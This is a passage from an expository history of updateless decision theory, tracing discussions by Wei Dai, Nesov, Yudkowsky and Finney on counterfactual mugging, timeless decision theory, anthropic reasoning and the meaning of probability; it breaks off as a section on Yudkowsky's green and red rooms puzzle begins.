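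Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to LessWrong, replied on 7 June that the problem affected every kind of uncertainty, because "possible worlds can trade with each other." If someone in one possible world can work out what you would do in another, and treats you accordingly, your behaviour in the second world affects the first. Copies in the same world can affect each other through ordinary physics, but influence between possible worlds requires a mind that can reason about what would have happened. Nesov therefore regarded independence as an approximation that would fail as minds got better at such reasoning.

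Dai thought this had radical implications, and suggested that perhaps all sufficiently intelligent agents, in all possible worlds, ought to compromise on one set of preferences. Dai also asked whether probabilities still had any role in Nesov's approach. Another reader rejected the idea of trade between possible worlds, and argued that anyone whose possible futures seem to interact has described them wrongly.

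### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov had already published an example of such an interaction in *Counterfactual Mugging* (March 2009). Omega, an honest being who can predict what people will do, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet Omega again.

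Before the toss, a policy of refusing is worth nothing, and a policy of paying is worth

−$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950

After the toss, paying just costs you $100. If you had known about the offer in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing to pay. Nesov ruled this out by having Omega explain the game only after the coin has landed. Nesov also stipulated that the coin lands tails in nearly all branches of a quantum universe, so you can't console yourself that another version of you has received the $10,000.

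An agent who updates refuses to pay, because it now assigns heads probability zero. Updating and planning ahead lead to different choices here, unlike in the doctor's test, because your reward on heads depends on what you would do on tails. The reader who objected to trade between possible worlds was partly right, because the usual probability-weighted sum of values still works for counterfactual mugging if we apply it to policies and use the probabilities from before the toss.

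Nesov's readers disagreed about whether you should pay Omega. One pointed out that if the coin had landed heads, Omega might have told you that you missed out on $10,000 because it predicted you would refuse to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when the coin lands tails. Another answered that the coin has already landed, and that paying now cannot get you the $10,000. Both are right about the money, but they disagree about whether to judge the choice from before or after the toss, and calculating the payoffs doesn't settle this.

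Another reader invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you are certain to meet exactly one of the two, and let *p* be the probability that it is No-mega. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about a third. If you chose by your starting probabilities, you would still have to take No-mega into account after Omega had turned up, so the case for paying depends on how likely you initially considered each predictor.

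Gary Drescher had thought of a similar case before Nesov. In a comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he described it as an example from *Good and Real*, which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 2006. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the large box turns out to be empty, and Drescher argued that it is still rational to leave the thousand dollars behind. Like Nesov, he used the original probabilities of the random event, but he thought Nesov's version made the point more clearly.

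### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky had been working on a different theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), but had been saving the details for a possible PhD thesis. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) summarized it on 19 August, six days after Dai's post. The theory starts from a problem about two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that are both about to multiply 123 by 456. You know the exact physical state of each, but you haven't done the multiplication. If someone tells you that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you immediately know what the one on Venus shows.

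This is a problem for causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. In a standard causal graph, if you know everything that led up to two events, and neither affects the other, learning about one should not change your beliefs about the other. Yudkowsky's solution was to add a point to the graph for the result of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays. You were uncertain about a fact of arithmetic, which is a case of logical uncertainty.

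An agent's decision is the result of a computation. An agent that follows TDT chooses as if it were setting that result, and therefore the behaviour of everything that runs or simulates the same computation. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast depends on the computation the agent is now carrying out, so the agent expects to find the million if it takes only the closed box. Two exact copies in separate rooms can reason about each other in the same way.

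Yudkowsky did not want to get these answers from EDT, because of how it handles another standard problem, the smoking lesion. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. A follower of EDT gives up smoking because smokers tend to have the lesion, even though giving up does nothing to prevent cancer. A follower of TDT smokes, because the lesion does not depend on the result of the agent's computation. *Timeless Decision Theory*, a later and more formal paper by Yudkowsky, also derives cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. For prisoners who are exact copies, this reverses the conclusion Dai reached in 2002.

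But under TDT, an agent updates on what it has observed, and so it refuses to pay Omega. In July 2009 Yudkowsky listed counterfactual mugging among the problems that TDT could not solve. He thought that paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, meaning that an agent who expected such offers and could rewrite its own decision rule would make itself pay, but he lacked a general rule that led to this answer.

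### The algorithm of 13 August 2009

Dai reached a similar treatment of computations by different reasoning, and told Yudkowsky that it followed from Tegmark's multiverse. If all mathematical structures exist, a choice can have only logical consequences, which answers the objection Dai had raised in 1998.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* invites the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has three parts to work with:

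- S, its own source code;
- X, a string of bits that contains all its memories and everything it senses;
- Y, the string that it outputs, which is its decision.

To choose what S should return when the input is X, the algorithm has to compare what happens if S returns Y with what happens if it returns some other string, Z. The most direct effect is on any program that runs S as a subroutine with input X. That program will receive Y instead of Z, and we can trace what it does next. The choice can also indirectly affect a program that uses S′, which has different code from S but always gives the same output. If S returns Y, so does S′, so what that program does also depends on the choice.

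Dai then treated the physical universe as a program that contains S. S doesn't know which program our universe is, so the programmer gives it a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on. A complete run of P1 is an execution history, E1, which includes everything that happens in that world. The programmer also gives S a utility function, U, which assigns a value to each combination of histories.

When S receives X, it considers each possible output Y in turn. It estimates how likely each combination of histories would be if S returned Y on this input. These estimates are P_Y. It then returns the output, Y*, that has the highest expected utility:

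Y* = the Y that maximizes Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩)

The formula deals with two kinds of uncertainty in different places. P_Y covers only uncertainty about mathematics, such as what a complicated program will do if S returns Y. Uncertainty about which world is actual belongs to U. If what you want to happen in one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others, U is a weighted sum:

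U = *w*1 × *u*1(E1) + *w*2 × *u*2(E2) + *w*3 × *u*3(E3) + …

The weights *w*1, *w*2 and so on serve as starting probabilities. The observation X never changes them; it only identifies which runs of S the algorithm is now choosing for.

This also deals with the difficulties that Dai and Nesov had discussed in June. Since *u*1 evaluates the whole history E1, the value of what happens to one copy can depend on what happens to other copies in the same world. If someone's preferences about different worlds aren't independent either, U need not be a weighted sum. Dai still relied on the Axiom of Independence for uncertainty about mathematics, where the algorithm maximizes expected utility in the usual way, but he called this a temporary placeholder.

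The proposal left out two difficult steps. Nobody knew how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements systematically, so Dai assumed that the AI had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to do this. Nobody knew how to translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs, either. In the comments, Dai admitted that the proposal had "huge gaps that need to be filled."

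### Paying Omega

Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging, written as a short program. The AI begins with $100. Dai swapped the sides of the coin, making heads the bad result. If the coin lands heads, the program runs S with the input "heads" and takes away the $100 if S's output is to pay. If it lands tails, the program uses a predictor to determine what S would do on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that S would pay. Heads and tails each have a weight of one half.

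If the predictor is perfect and utility is equal to money, the results are as follows.

| Output of S on "heads" | Balance if heads | Balance if tails | Planning-stage value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

S therefore pays. The difference is $4,950, the same as in Nesov's calculation. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Paying costs $100 with probability one half, and the prize is a hundred times as large, so S should pay as long as paying raises the probability that the predictor predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

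An agent who updated on "heads" would ignore the tails column and keep the $100. S cannot ignore that column, because what S returns on "heads" affects what happens after tails. S needs no special rule about predictors, since it considers everything its output affects.

### How updating reappears

Dai's second example shows that S can learn from experience even though it never updates. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. The program draws them one at a time without replacement, and before each draw S has to state the probability that the next ball will be red. S receives the colours drawn so far as its input. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, so it gets 0 for being certain and right, and −1 for saying one half.

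Suppose the first ball was red. Four of the remaining nine balls are red, so an agent who updates answers 4/9. S instead keeps its original weights on all 10 factorial (3,628,800) possible orders in which the balls might come out, and looks for the answer to the input "red" that gives the best average score over all of them.

In half the orders the first ball is white, so the program never runs S with the input "red", and the answer to that input doesn't affect the score. In the other 1,814,400 orders the first ball is red, and the second ball is also red in 806,400 of them, or 4/9. The logarithmic score is highest on average when the stated probability matches the actual proportion, so the best answer is 4/9.

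In Dai's sample run, S goes on to answer 3/8, then 3/7, and so on, until no red balls remain and it answers 0. Its total score is about −7.98, compared with −10 if it had ignored the colours and answered one half every time.

So when an observation means the present choice cannot affect a world, S gets the same result as an agent who updates. Updating also rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, but this doesn't change which option is best. In a comment on the post, Steve Rayhawk suggested that Bayesian updating might be only an approximation that works when an agent's actions meet certain independence conditions.

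### Copies as calls to the same program

Dai's third example was Tegmark's multiverse. In that setting, the AI would need preferences about all mathematical structures, and would try to improve whatever parts of mathematics depended on its output. Dai proposed this as the default case for a general decision theory, because we can't rule out that all these structures exist. One reader objected that it was too early to consider such a case when the theory had not yet dealt with simple ones. Dai replied that the example was meant to show how much work remained.

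None of the three examples is a standard anthropic puzzle, and the post does not mention Sleeping Beauty, the Doomsday Argument or the copying experiment of 1997. Yet three weeks later, in *torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher* (2009), Dai wrote that puzzles in anthropic reasoning were "what prompted me to consider UDT originally", and offered this later post to readers who thought that counterfactual mugging was not a sufficient reason to adopt the theory. In the comments on the August post, Dai noted that the oracle of 2001 already contained the essential idea. Dai recalled thinking in 2001 that this was "a really alien way of reasoning and making decisions" which people would probably be unable to practise.

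The algorithm applies to copies unchanged. In the vaccine game, the world program runs S twice, once for the original and once for the clone. The two rooms are identical and the copies have the same memories, so both runs receive the same input X and must return the same output. S compares the histories in which both outputs are A, both are B, or both are C, and chooses C. Because S is choosing the output of both runs, the question of which one is "me" doesn't arise.

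Yudkowsky gave a more extreme example in the comments. If a coin lands tails, you wake up in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy of you wakes up in a red room and a googolplex of copies (1 followed by a googol of zeros) wake up in green ones. You wake up and see that your room is red. Under SSA, with all the copies in the reference class, you should be almost certain that the coin landed tails, because hardly any of the copies see a red room if it lands heads. But each of the two world programs runs S exactly once with the input "red", so Dai's algorithm bets as if heads and tails were equally likely, as you would under SIA. Yudkowsky called this "a huge bullet to bite", since it seemed to mean either accepting SIA or giving up anthropic reasoning altogether.

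These cases support only part of the theory. The vaccine game is a good reason to choose for all one's instances together and to evaluate whole histories, but not to ignore evidence about which world is actual, since both copies see the same thing in the same world. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent who updated according to SIA would make the same bets as S. Counterfactual mugging, which involves a prediction and needs no copies, was the case that required an agent to act against what it had learned about the coin.

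It is also unclear how similar another program has to be before S should count it as an instance of itself. In 1997, Dai had asked about clones with a 1% defect. The program of such a clone isn't exactly S, but its output might still depend on what S returns. The algorithm leaves this question to the mathematical intuition subroutine. Dai and Yudkowsky soon disagreed about a similar case, in which two people each write an AI and the AIs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. Dai expected both people to program their AIs to defect, because he thought their decisions were independent. Yudkowsky replied that Dai was predicting what nearly all programmers would do by working out what made sense, which he could do only if their decisions were related. Without a theory of logical uncertainty, neither could calculate how strongly the decisions were related.

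### The name

Dai did not name the theory in his post. He remarked only that the algorithm does no explicit Bayesian updating. The name seems to have come from Yudkowsky, who first congratulated Dai for finding the key idea behind TDT and then realized that Dai's algorithm also solved counterfactual mugging. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that some argument might force one to accept Dai's "updateless" decision theory, putting the word in quotation marks. By 19 August, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* was crediting Nesov and Dai with "their updateless decision theory", and Nesov had adopted the name to distinguish the idea from TDT.

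Yudkowsky named both Dai and Nesov because Dai had insisted that Nesov deserved the credit for the idea of not updating. Nesov had recommended this approach for months and had designed counterfactual mugging to show where it was useful. Rayhawk and a colleague, Anna, had thought of a similar rule about four months before Nesov posted his idea, but didn't publish it, partly because it did not explain how to reason about unknown mathematical facts. Dai claimed credit only for understanding Nesov's idea and expressing it more clearly. This was too modest, since the algorithm also shows how an agent can identify everything that depends on its choice, including the behaviour of its copies.

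Nesov himself thought that "updateless decision theory" was a rather empty label. An agent that chooses the best policy in advance will, almost by definition, not want to change it later, but that doesn't explain how to find the policy. Yudkowsky replied that Dai's algorithm had an advantage over choosing a complete policy in advance, because it could find the right output for each input as it arrived. Six months later, Dai found that choosing one output at a time could go wrong, and changed the algorithm to choose a whole policy.

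## How questions of probability became questions of value

*Towards a New Decision Theory* describes an algorithm whose utility function includes both the weights on possible worlds and the values of what happens in each world. Most people would call these weights probabilities and expect them to depend on the facts, not on anyone's preferences. Dai had questioned that expectation since December 2001, when he discussed it with Hal Finney on the everything-list.

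Dai imagined that only two universes are logically possible, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment that has different results in A and B. Before the experiment, someone offers you a bet that wins you $10 in A and loses you $10 in B. The usual answer is to accept, because 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 is a gain of $8, but this assumes that you care about each universe in proportion to its measure. Someone who cares only about B will refuse. Dai thought it could be rational to refuse even if A were the only real universe, since B would still exist in a mathematical sense and a person might care about it. Pointing out that most people go by the measure doesn't justify doing so, because "most" here already means most by measure.

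Finney replied that measure is more than a number attached to a universe. The theory that all universes exist also needs a rule linking them to experience, and under that rule you are likely to experience the consequences of a choice in proportion to their measure. Without this rule, the theory could not explain anything we see. He compared Dai's bettor to someone in a single universe who always bets against an outcome with a 90% chance because they care only about the unlikely case. Finney granted that such betting is rational in a sense, but said it will usually turn out badly.

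Dai answered that evolution would eliminate such people in a single universe, but that in a multiverse, the person who cares only about B does very well in B and badly only in universes that don't matter to them. Your position is symmetrical, because you do well in A and badly in B. Dai also denied that people should value only their own experiences. If they did, they would do nothing but re-run simulations of their favourite ones, whereas people write wills and set up foundations whose effects they will never see.

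Finney thought that measure broke the symmetry, since each of us is more likely to be in a high-measure world. He imagined two simulated worlds with conscious inhabitants. Labelling one of them "0.9" would not affect the people inside, but running it nine times as often might make its inhabitants more likely to experience that world. Dai replied that the inhabitants wouldn't notice the extra runs either, and that it wasn't obvious why they should care nine times as much about a world because someone had run it nine times.

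By then Dai had an alternative, in which all possible universes exist and there is no objective measure on them. Measure is part of a person's utility function, and expresses how much they care about each universe. A theory of everything is then meant to show people how to act, given the measure they have adopted. Schmidhuber, for example, had proposed a Speed Prior, which favours universes that a computer can generate quickly. Someone who adopted it as their measure should act as if they expected large-scale quantum computing to be impossible.

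Dai and Finney were partly answering different questions, as in the exchange with Mallah earlier that year. Dai wanted to know what to do, while Finney wanted to know why we observe the world we do, which caring about a universe does not explain.

### Trading probability for utility

Dai's August 2002 framework gave a more technical reason to connect measure with values, since only the product of an observer-moment's probability and its utility affects a decision.

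Suppose you may be an original or a clone, and a button makes the original 3 units better off and the clone 2 units worse off. If you give each possibility a probability of 1/2, pressing the button is worth 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 2 = 0.5. Someone else may give being the original a probability of only 1/4, but count each unit for the original twice as heavily as you do, and each unit for the clone two thirds as heavily. For this person, pressing is worth 1/4 × 6 − 3/4 × 4/3, which is also 0.5. The two of you will also agree about every other button, so nobody could tell from your choices who holds which view.

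Ordinary bets can also be explained by either probabilities or values. Someone who bets heavily on rain may consider rain likely, or may just have more use for money when it rains. We usually rule out the second explanation by assuming that a dollar is worth the same whatever the weather. For copies, we would similarly have to assume that a dollar matters as much to each person in a world with a trillion copies as to the only person in a smaller world. People can reasonably disagree about this, and evidence about the worlds doesn't settle it.

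### Weighting observers by simplicity

A rival view held that measure is objective. Dai had suggested it himself in 1999, but by 2005 its defender was Finney. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) named it after its two parts, the universal distribution and the absolute self-selection assumption, and it later became known as UDASSA.

The universal distribution gives every pattern of information a weight, called its measure. This is the probability that a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, outputs the pattern when its program is a random string of bits. A particular program of *n* bits comes up with probability 1/2 to the power *n*, so *Summary of UDASSA* puts the measure of a pattern at roughly 1/2 to the power of the length of its shortest program. A pattern whose shortest program is ten bits longer therefore has about a thousandth of the measure.

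Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you should treat your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments. Finney combined this with the universal distribution and concluded that you are more likely to be a pattern with a high measure. He acknowledged that this was vague, since it seemed to allow that you might be a table or the number 3. He wanted to consider only patterns similar to us in complexity and nature, which leaves part of the reference class problem unsolved.

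The theory is attractive because it gives a reason to expect an orderly world. Finney suspected that most of the measure of observers like us comes from programs with two parts. One part generates a universe with simple laws, and the other finds an observer in it. Together they can be much shorter than a program that lists everything in the observer's mind.

Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, attacked the idea of sampling with a thought experiment. A mad scientist has scanned your brain, destroying it, and now runs you as a simulation that you can never leave. He rolls a fair ten-sided die and, if it lands on 0, makes 90 extra copies of you. He then asks you whether it landed on 0. If you answer correctly, he will support your spouse and children. The copies are identical and deterministic, so they must all give the same answer.

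Nine of the die's ten possible results leave one copy of you each, and the tenth, a 0, leaves 91. If you are a random draw from these 100 copies, the probability that the die landed on 0 is 91%. Yet you should clearly answer that it did not, because your family then gets the money in nine cases out of ten. Dai pointed out that the reasoning behind this answer uses only the measure of the outcomes you care about, not the probability of being any particular copy. When nobody can copy minds, the measure of an observer-moment is proportional to the measure of the outcomes it affects, and Dai thought this was why treating yourself as a random draw seemed so natural.

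Stathis Papaioannou replied that the example works because the scientist copies you but not your family. If he copied them too, or if you wanted some reward for yourself on a 0, the answer might change. Finney thought the 91% probability would be hard to deny if the copies ran for a few days and became 91 different people. Even then you would ignore it when choosing for your family, so he doubted that this showed anything wrong with the probability. Dai answered that if we end up ignoring the probability, there's no reason to calculate it.

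Dai later reposted the argument in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, where a reader defended the 91% by pointing out that the family gets paid once per universe, not once per copy. A copy that thinks this way credits itself with only 1/91 of the payment if the die landed on 0. Answering "0" is then worth 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01 of the payment and answering "not 0" is worth 0.09, the same nine-to-one ratio as in Dai's calculation. So the example does not refute the 91%, but it shows that you can't use the number to choose an answer until you decide how to divide the credit among the copies.

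Another reader doubted that UDASSA gives 91%. A program that specifies one of about 90 copies needs six or seven extra bits, which reduces each copy's measure by a factor of about 90 and leaves the probability of a 0 at 10%. But Finney had held that even exact copies add measure. The answer depends on how the second part of the program locates its observer. If it specifies a position in space, each copy has its own position and adds its own measure. If it follows the original person and then selects one of the copies, the copies share the original's measure.

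Each of the infinitely many universal Turing machines defines a different universal distribution, and Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, could not imagine what would justify choosing one of these distributions as the objective measure. Finney defended the universal distribution on the grounds that any two versions agree to within a constant factor. That is enough for predictions based on a lot of data, but the constant can be very large, and a single decision between two worlds may depend on it.

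Dai's other objection was that computation is only a small part of mathematics. Dai (2005) had illustrated the problem two years earlier in *is induction unformalizable?*, which imagined aliens who sell black boxes that can determine whether any given program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, which no computer can solve in general. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, conceded that the universal distribution gives such boxes probability zero, which is a reason not to adopt it unless we are certain that they can't exist. Under Bayes' rule, no number of successful tests can raise a probability of zero.

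Dai had tried replacing the universal distribution with one based on set theory, in which sets with shorter descriptions have more measure. This covers far more of mathematics, but someone still has to choose a formal set theory, and there may be things that no set can represent. Dai therefore gave up on an objective measure. Without sampling, no such measure is needed, and the remaining weights can express how much a person cares about each outcome. He worried that an AI programmed with UDASSA would never accept that anything non-computable existed, whatever evidence it saw. Bruno Marchal replied that even a simple formal system of arithmetic can prove that non-computable things exist. That is true of mathematical objects, but an AI could accept such a proof and still give no weight to a non-computable physical black box.

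UDASSA also has odd implications for values. It seems to give people a reason to make themselves easier to find, for instance by building a large arrow that points at them. In *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?* (2007), Dai, who no longer supported the theory, did not think this objection was devastating. The theory might imply that such an arrow is desirable, other things being equal, but the resources could still be more useful elsewhere.

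### Sleeping Beauty buys a ticket

The same issue arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem if we ask what Beauty should do rather than what she should believe. Each time she wakes, she may buy a ticket that costs *c* and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. She can't tell her awakenings apart, so her policy must be to buy every time or never.

Suppose first that every ticket counts. If the coin lands heads, Beauty wakes once and loses *c*. If it lands tails, she wakes twice and gains 1 − *c* each time. The planning-stage value of buying is

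1/2 × (−*c*) + 1/2 × 2(1 − *c*) = 1 − 3*c*/2

so she should buy when *c* is below 2/3. Now suppose the researchers count only one ticket per experiment and refund the other. The value becomes

1/2 × (−*c*) + 1/2 × (1 − *c*) = 1/2 − *c*

so she should buy only when *c* is below 1/2. At a price of 0.60, buying gains her 0.10 on average under one rule and loses her 0.10 under the other.

A thirder who considered only the ticket in hand would pay up to 2/3 for it, and a halfer would pay up to 1/2. Beauty reaches both prices while keeping the probability of heads at 1/2. Agents who update may reach different prices, however, if they allow for their other awakenings.

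We can treat her stated confidence in the same way. Suppose the researchers ask her for the probability of heads and score her answer logarithmically, as in Dai's example with the urn. If they score every awakening, her best answer is 1/3, because she is scored twice on tails. If they score her once per experiment, her best answer is 1/2. A halfer and a thirder could agree on this and still argue about which answer is her real degree of belief.

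In the cases so far, the rules of the bet determine how many tickets count. The right choice is less clear if the costs and prizes are experiences that Beauty will forget, such as a slight headache and a good breakfast. She then has to decide how much better it is to have the same good morning twice, and she cannot work this out from facts about the coin. If two identical gains are worth *k* times as much as one, she should buy when *c* is below *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 2/3 if *k* is 2, 1/2 if *k* is 1, and 3/5 if *k* is 1.5.

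### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom devised a thought experiment, the presumptuous philosopher, as an objection to SIA. In 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers if T1 is true and a trillion trillion trillion if T2 is true. The physical arguments favour neither, and the physicists are about to do a simple experiment that will refute one of them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because T2 is already about a trillion times as likely as T1, which is what SIA implies.

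Most people find this absurd, but some of Dai's readers on LessWrong did not. One pointed out that the known universe has kept getting bigger, so a philosopher who had always bet on a larger one would have done well. Another answered that the Big Bang theory replaced the Steady State theory, even though the Steady State theory implied a larger universe. A third imagined an endless list of theories, each with half the starting probability of the one before but a trillion times as many observers. SIA makes each theory 500 billion times as likely as the one before, so the probabilities cannot add up to one.

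Dai first analysed the case in a message that *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 13 August 2002. To make it precise, he supposed that the larger world consists of a trillion copies of the smaller one, identical at least until the experiment. You are the person in charge, so there is either one of you or a trillion. The experiment costs $1 per copy. If you skip it and assume T2, you lose $*x* only in the smaller world, where you waste money trying to contact copies that don't exist.

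You can think of yourself as all your copies at once. Each world then has a probability of one half, and you should be indifferent when losing $*x* is as bad as one person losing $1 plus a trillion copies losing $1 each. You can also think of yourself as just one of the people you might be, with some probability *q* of being in the smaller world. In that case you should be indifferent when a certain loss of $1 is as bad as a loss of $*x* with probability *q*. If both methods are to give the same answer, then

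*q* = 1/(1 + *k*)

where *k* is how many times worse it is for a trillion copies to lose $1 each than for one person to lose it. If the losses simply add up, *k* is a trillion and *q* is almost exactly one in a trillion, as under SIA. If a trillion identical losses are no worse than one, *k* is 1 and *q* is one half. Dai thought that *k* could reasonably be anything in between, and concluded that no principle of rationality could determine *q*, even though we call it a probability.

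This assumes that losing your own dollar is equally bad in both worlds. Dai noticed that one could instead fix *q* and let the badness of the loss vary. But if *q* were one half, one copy's loss in the larger world would have to be as bad as all trillion losses together, which he found completely unintuitive. Fixing *q* by SIA made no sense if the number of copies was infinite, because both *q* and the badness of one copy's loss would then be zero. That left *q* as a value judgement, which he found somewhat unsatisfactory.

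On 3 September 2009 Dai returned to the case using UDT. T1 and T2 each keep their starting probability of one half, because the agent does not update on its own existence. The experiment still costs a dollar, but wrongly assuming T2 now leads to a death, because someone will build a power plant based on the theory and it will explode. The larger world runs the agent's algorithm about a trillion times as often as the smaller one. So for every person that a policy of skipping the experiment would kill if T1 is true, it would save a trillion people a dollar each if T2 is true.

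Someone who adds up costs will probably skip the experiment, since no government would spend a trillion dollars to save one life. The philosopher also recommended skipping it, but this reason for doing so doesn't depend on believing that T2 is more likely. Someone who thinks that no number of one-dollar losses can outweigh a death will do the experiment, despite giving T2 the same probability as the first person does. Dai compared the choice to Yudkowsky's question of whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for an unimaginable number of people to get a speck of dust in the eye. He concluded that, in general, UDT converts problems of anthropic reasoning into ethical problems.

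Dai later explained this again with a bet that pays everyone $1 if T2 is true and costs everyone $1 if T1 is true. Someone who wants to maximize average welfare is indifferent, because the average rises by as much in one world as it falls in the other. Someone who wants to maximize total welfare accepts, because far more people win if T2 is true than lose if T1 is true. Dai thought most people have both kinds of moral intuition, which might be why SIA seems right in some thought experiments and wrong in others. He admitted it was unclear what a UDT agent with purely selfish values would do. The reader who had asked about the case felt cheated, having hoped for "a grand resolution."

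### Changing one's ethics or one's probabilities

Dai saw three possible responses to this link between ethics and probability:

- People with strong intuitions about probability and weak ones about morality can adjust their morality. If they are sure that the philosopher is wrong, they might decide that each person in the larger world matters less. Dai had argued along these lines for discounting individuals by a measure based on complexity.
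- People with strong moral intuitions and weak ones about probability can do the reverse. Dai had also argued that the choice of starting probabilities might be more or less arbitrary.
- People who think that beliefs shouldn't depend on morality in this way can reject the whole approach.

Dai had gone back and forth between adjusting morality and adjusting probabilities, and did not know which was right.

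One reader complained that UDT corrects some mistakes in the usual theories but answers none of the questions, leaving them all to an unspecified "preference". Dai replied that we can still learn about both probability and preference from the connection between them. A good argument for or against SIA, for example, is also an argument about what to prefer. Another reader agreed, because the link can expose a contradiction. Someone who accepts SIA and maximizes utility is committed to taking a 50% risk of killing a person to save $1, and might not have realized this. A third reader worried that the link would also spread errors, since a strong but mistaken intuition about one subject would distort the other.

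Dai's reply is fair, but the complaint is also largely correct. UDT specifies which beliefs and values fit together, but not which combination to adopt. This helps someone who is confident about one of the two, but not someone equally unsure about both.

A different objection came from a reader who cared only about the actual world. Such a person might as well update on their own existence, because the worlds this rules out don't matter to them. The reader thought they should pay for the experiment, and took this as a sign that they implicitly rejected SIA. Dai answered with counterfactual mugging. If you expect to meet predictors like Omega, you will want your future self to care about worlds that turn out not to be actual, because this makes you better off now.

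Dai's answer works against the general principle, but caring only about the actual world doesn't settle whether to do the experiment. If T2 is true, the actual world contains a trillion times as many people who each lose a dollar. To prefer the experiment, the reader must also think that these losses don't simply add up, which is an ethical view about large numbers of people. Another participant noted that "the world I am actually in" is hard to define if a multiverse contains many instances of you, who each think their own part of it is the real one. On that view, caring only about the actual world is itself an ethical principle.

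### Four interpretations of probability

Dai made the more general claim on 11 December 2009 in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, which treats probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world. The post lists four accounts of what these weights mean, all of which Dai had held or considered.

| What exists | What a probability represents | Dai's objections |
|---|---|---|
| One possible world | A belief about which world is real | It seems arbitrary which world is real, and we were lucky that it contains life |
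| All possible worlds | A belief about which world one is in | Before any observation, there is no reason to favour one world, but the weights can't all be equal |
| All possible worlds, to different degrees | How real each world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
| All possible worlds | How much one cares about each world | It seems arbitrary which worlds one cares about, but values may be allowed to be arbitrary |

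The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many possible worlds, and infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to one.

Dai considered arbitrariness the main problem for all four accounts. Starting probabilities are supposed to represent complete ignorance, but any particular set of them contains information. The universal distribution, for example, depends on the choice of a Turing machine. Dai argued that we can trust starting probabilities inherited through our genes only if evolution works roughly like Bayesian updating, in which case evolution needs starting probabilities of its own and the same question arises. He leaned towards interpreting probability as caring, because arbitrariness is less of a problem for that interpretation than for the others. It also fits UDT, and he thought this was a reason to take a UDT-like view of probability even without cases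 such as counterfactual mugging.

A reader objected that if the weights are a matter of preference, nothing is wrong with wishful thinking, such as giving all the weight to worlds where everything turns out well. Dai answered that rationality doesn't determine the weights, just as it doesn't determine a utility function, but the right decisions still follow from them. People don't care only about the worlds where they get what they want. Adopting such weights for comfort would be like changing your utility function so that everything had infinite value.

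The reader still asked why anyone should worry about worlds that are hard to improve, or pay special attention to simple ones, when there are infinitely many worlds where things go well by default. Dai asked whether the reader would put all their money into lottery tickets if someone proved that all possible worlds were real. If not, Dai suggested, perhaps they already cared more about simple worlds. The reader agreed that this was a good point, but wondered what they would actually experience. Their attempts at wishful thinking had always failed, and they took this as evidence that they would go on living in an orderly world.

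Dai's test shows how people behave, but not why. Someone might refuse the lottery tickets because they care more about simple worlds or because they expect to lose, and trading probability against utility in this way leaves their choice the same. Another reader asked what to make of the fact that coins land heads about half the time. Someone who cares equally about every sequence of tosses will bet as if the coin is fair, and these are the right bets, but the account doesn't explain why they see roughly equal numbers of heads and tails. Finney had wanted measure to explain this in 2001.

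In a later comment, Dai said he was still undecided whether the universal distribution is a fact about how much each observer-moment exists or a measure of how much he cares about it. He gave an example where the difference matters. UDASSA seems to give a simulation on a computer two atoms thick twice the measure of the same simulation on a computer one atom thick. Suppose you are living on the thicker computer, and its owner will either move you to the thinner one or toss a coin to decide whether to shut you down. If measure is an objective quantity of existence, and existence is all that matters, you should be indifferent. If measure represents caring, you can prefer to move, because your values need not follow the simplest formula. *what does probability really mean*, a LessWrong post from December 2022, describes caring as the interpretation many people there seem to prefer, though its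 author had reservations.

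## Two puzzles in which the plan and the updated judgement disagree

Counterfactual mugging depends on a predictor, so anyone who doubts that a being like Omega could exist can dismiss it. In September 2009 Yudkowsky and Dai each posted a puzzle on LessWrong in which the best plan conflicts with updating even without a predictor. Yudkowsky's is about copies of a person in coloured rooms. Dai's, which he took from economics, is about a forgetful motorist.

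### Green rooms and red rooms

*Outlawing Anthropics* (Yudkowsky, 2009) uses an unknown binary digit of pi as a coin. You go to sleep, and an experimenter makes twenty copies of you. On heads, eighteen wake up in green rooms and two in red rooms. On tails, the numbers are reversed. If you wake up in a green room, how confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

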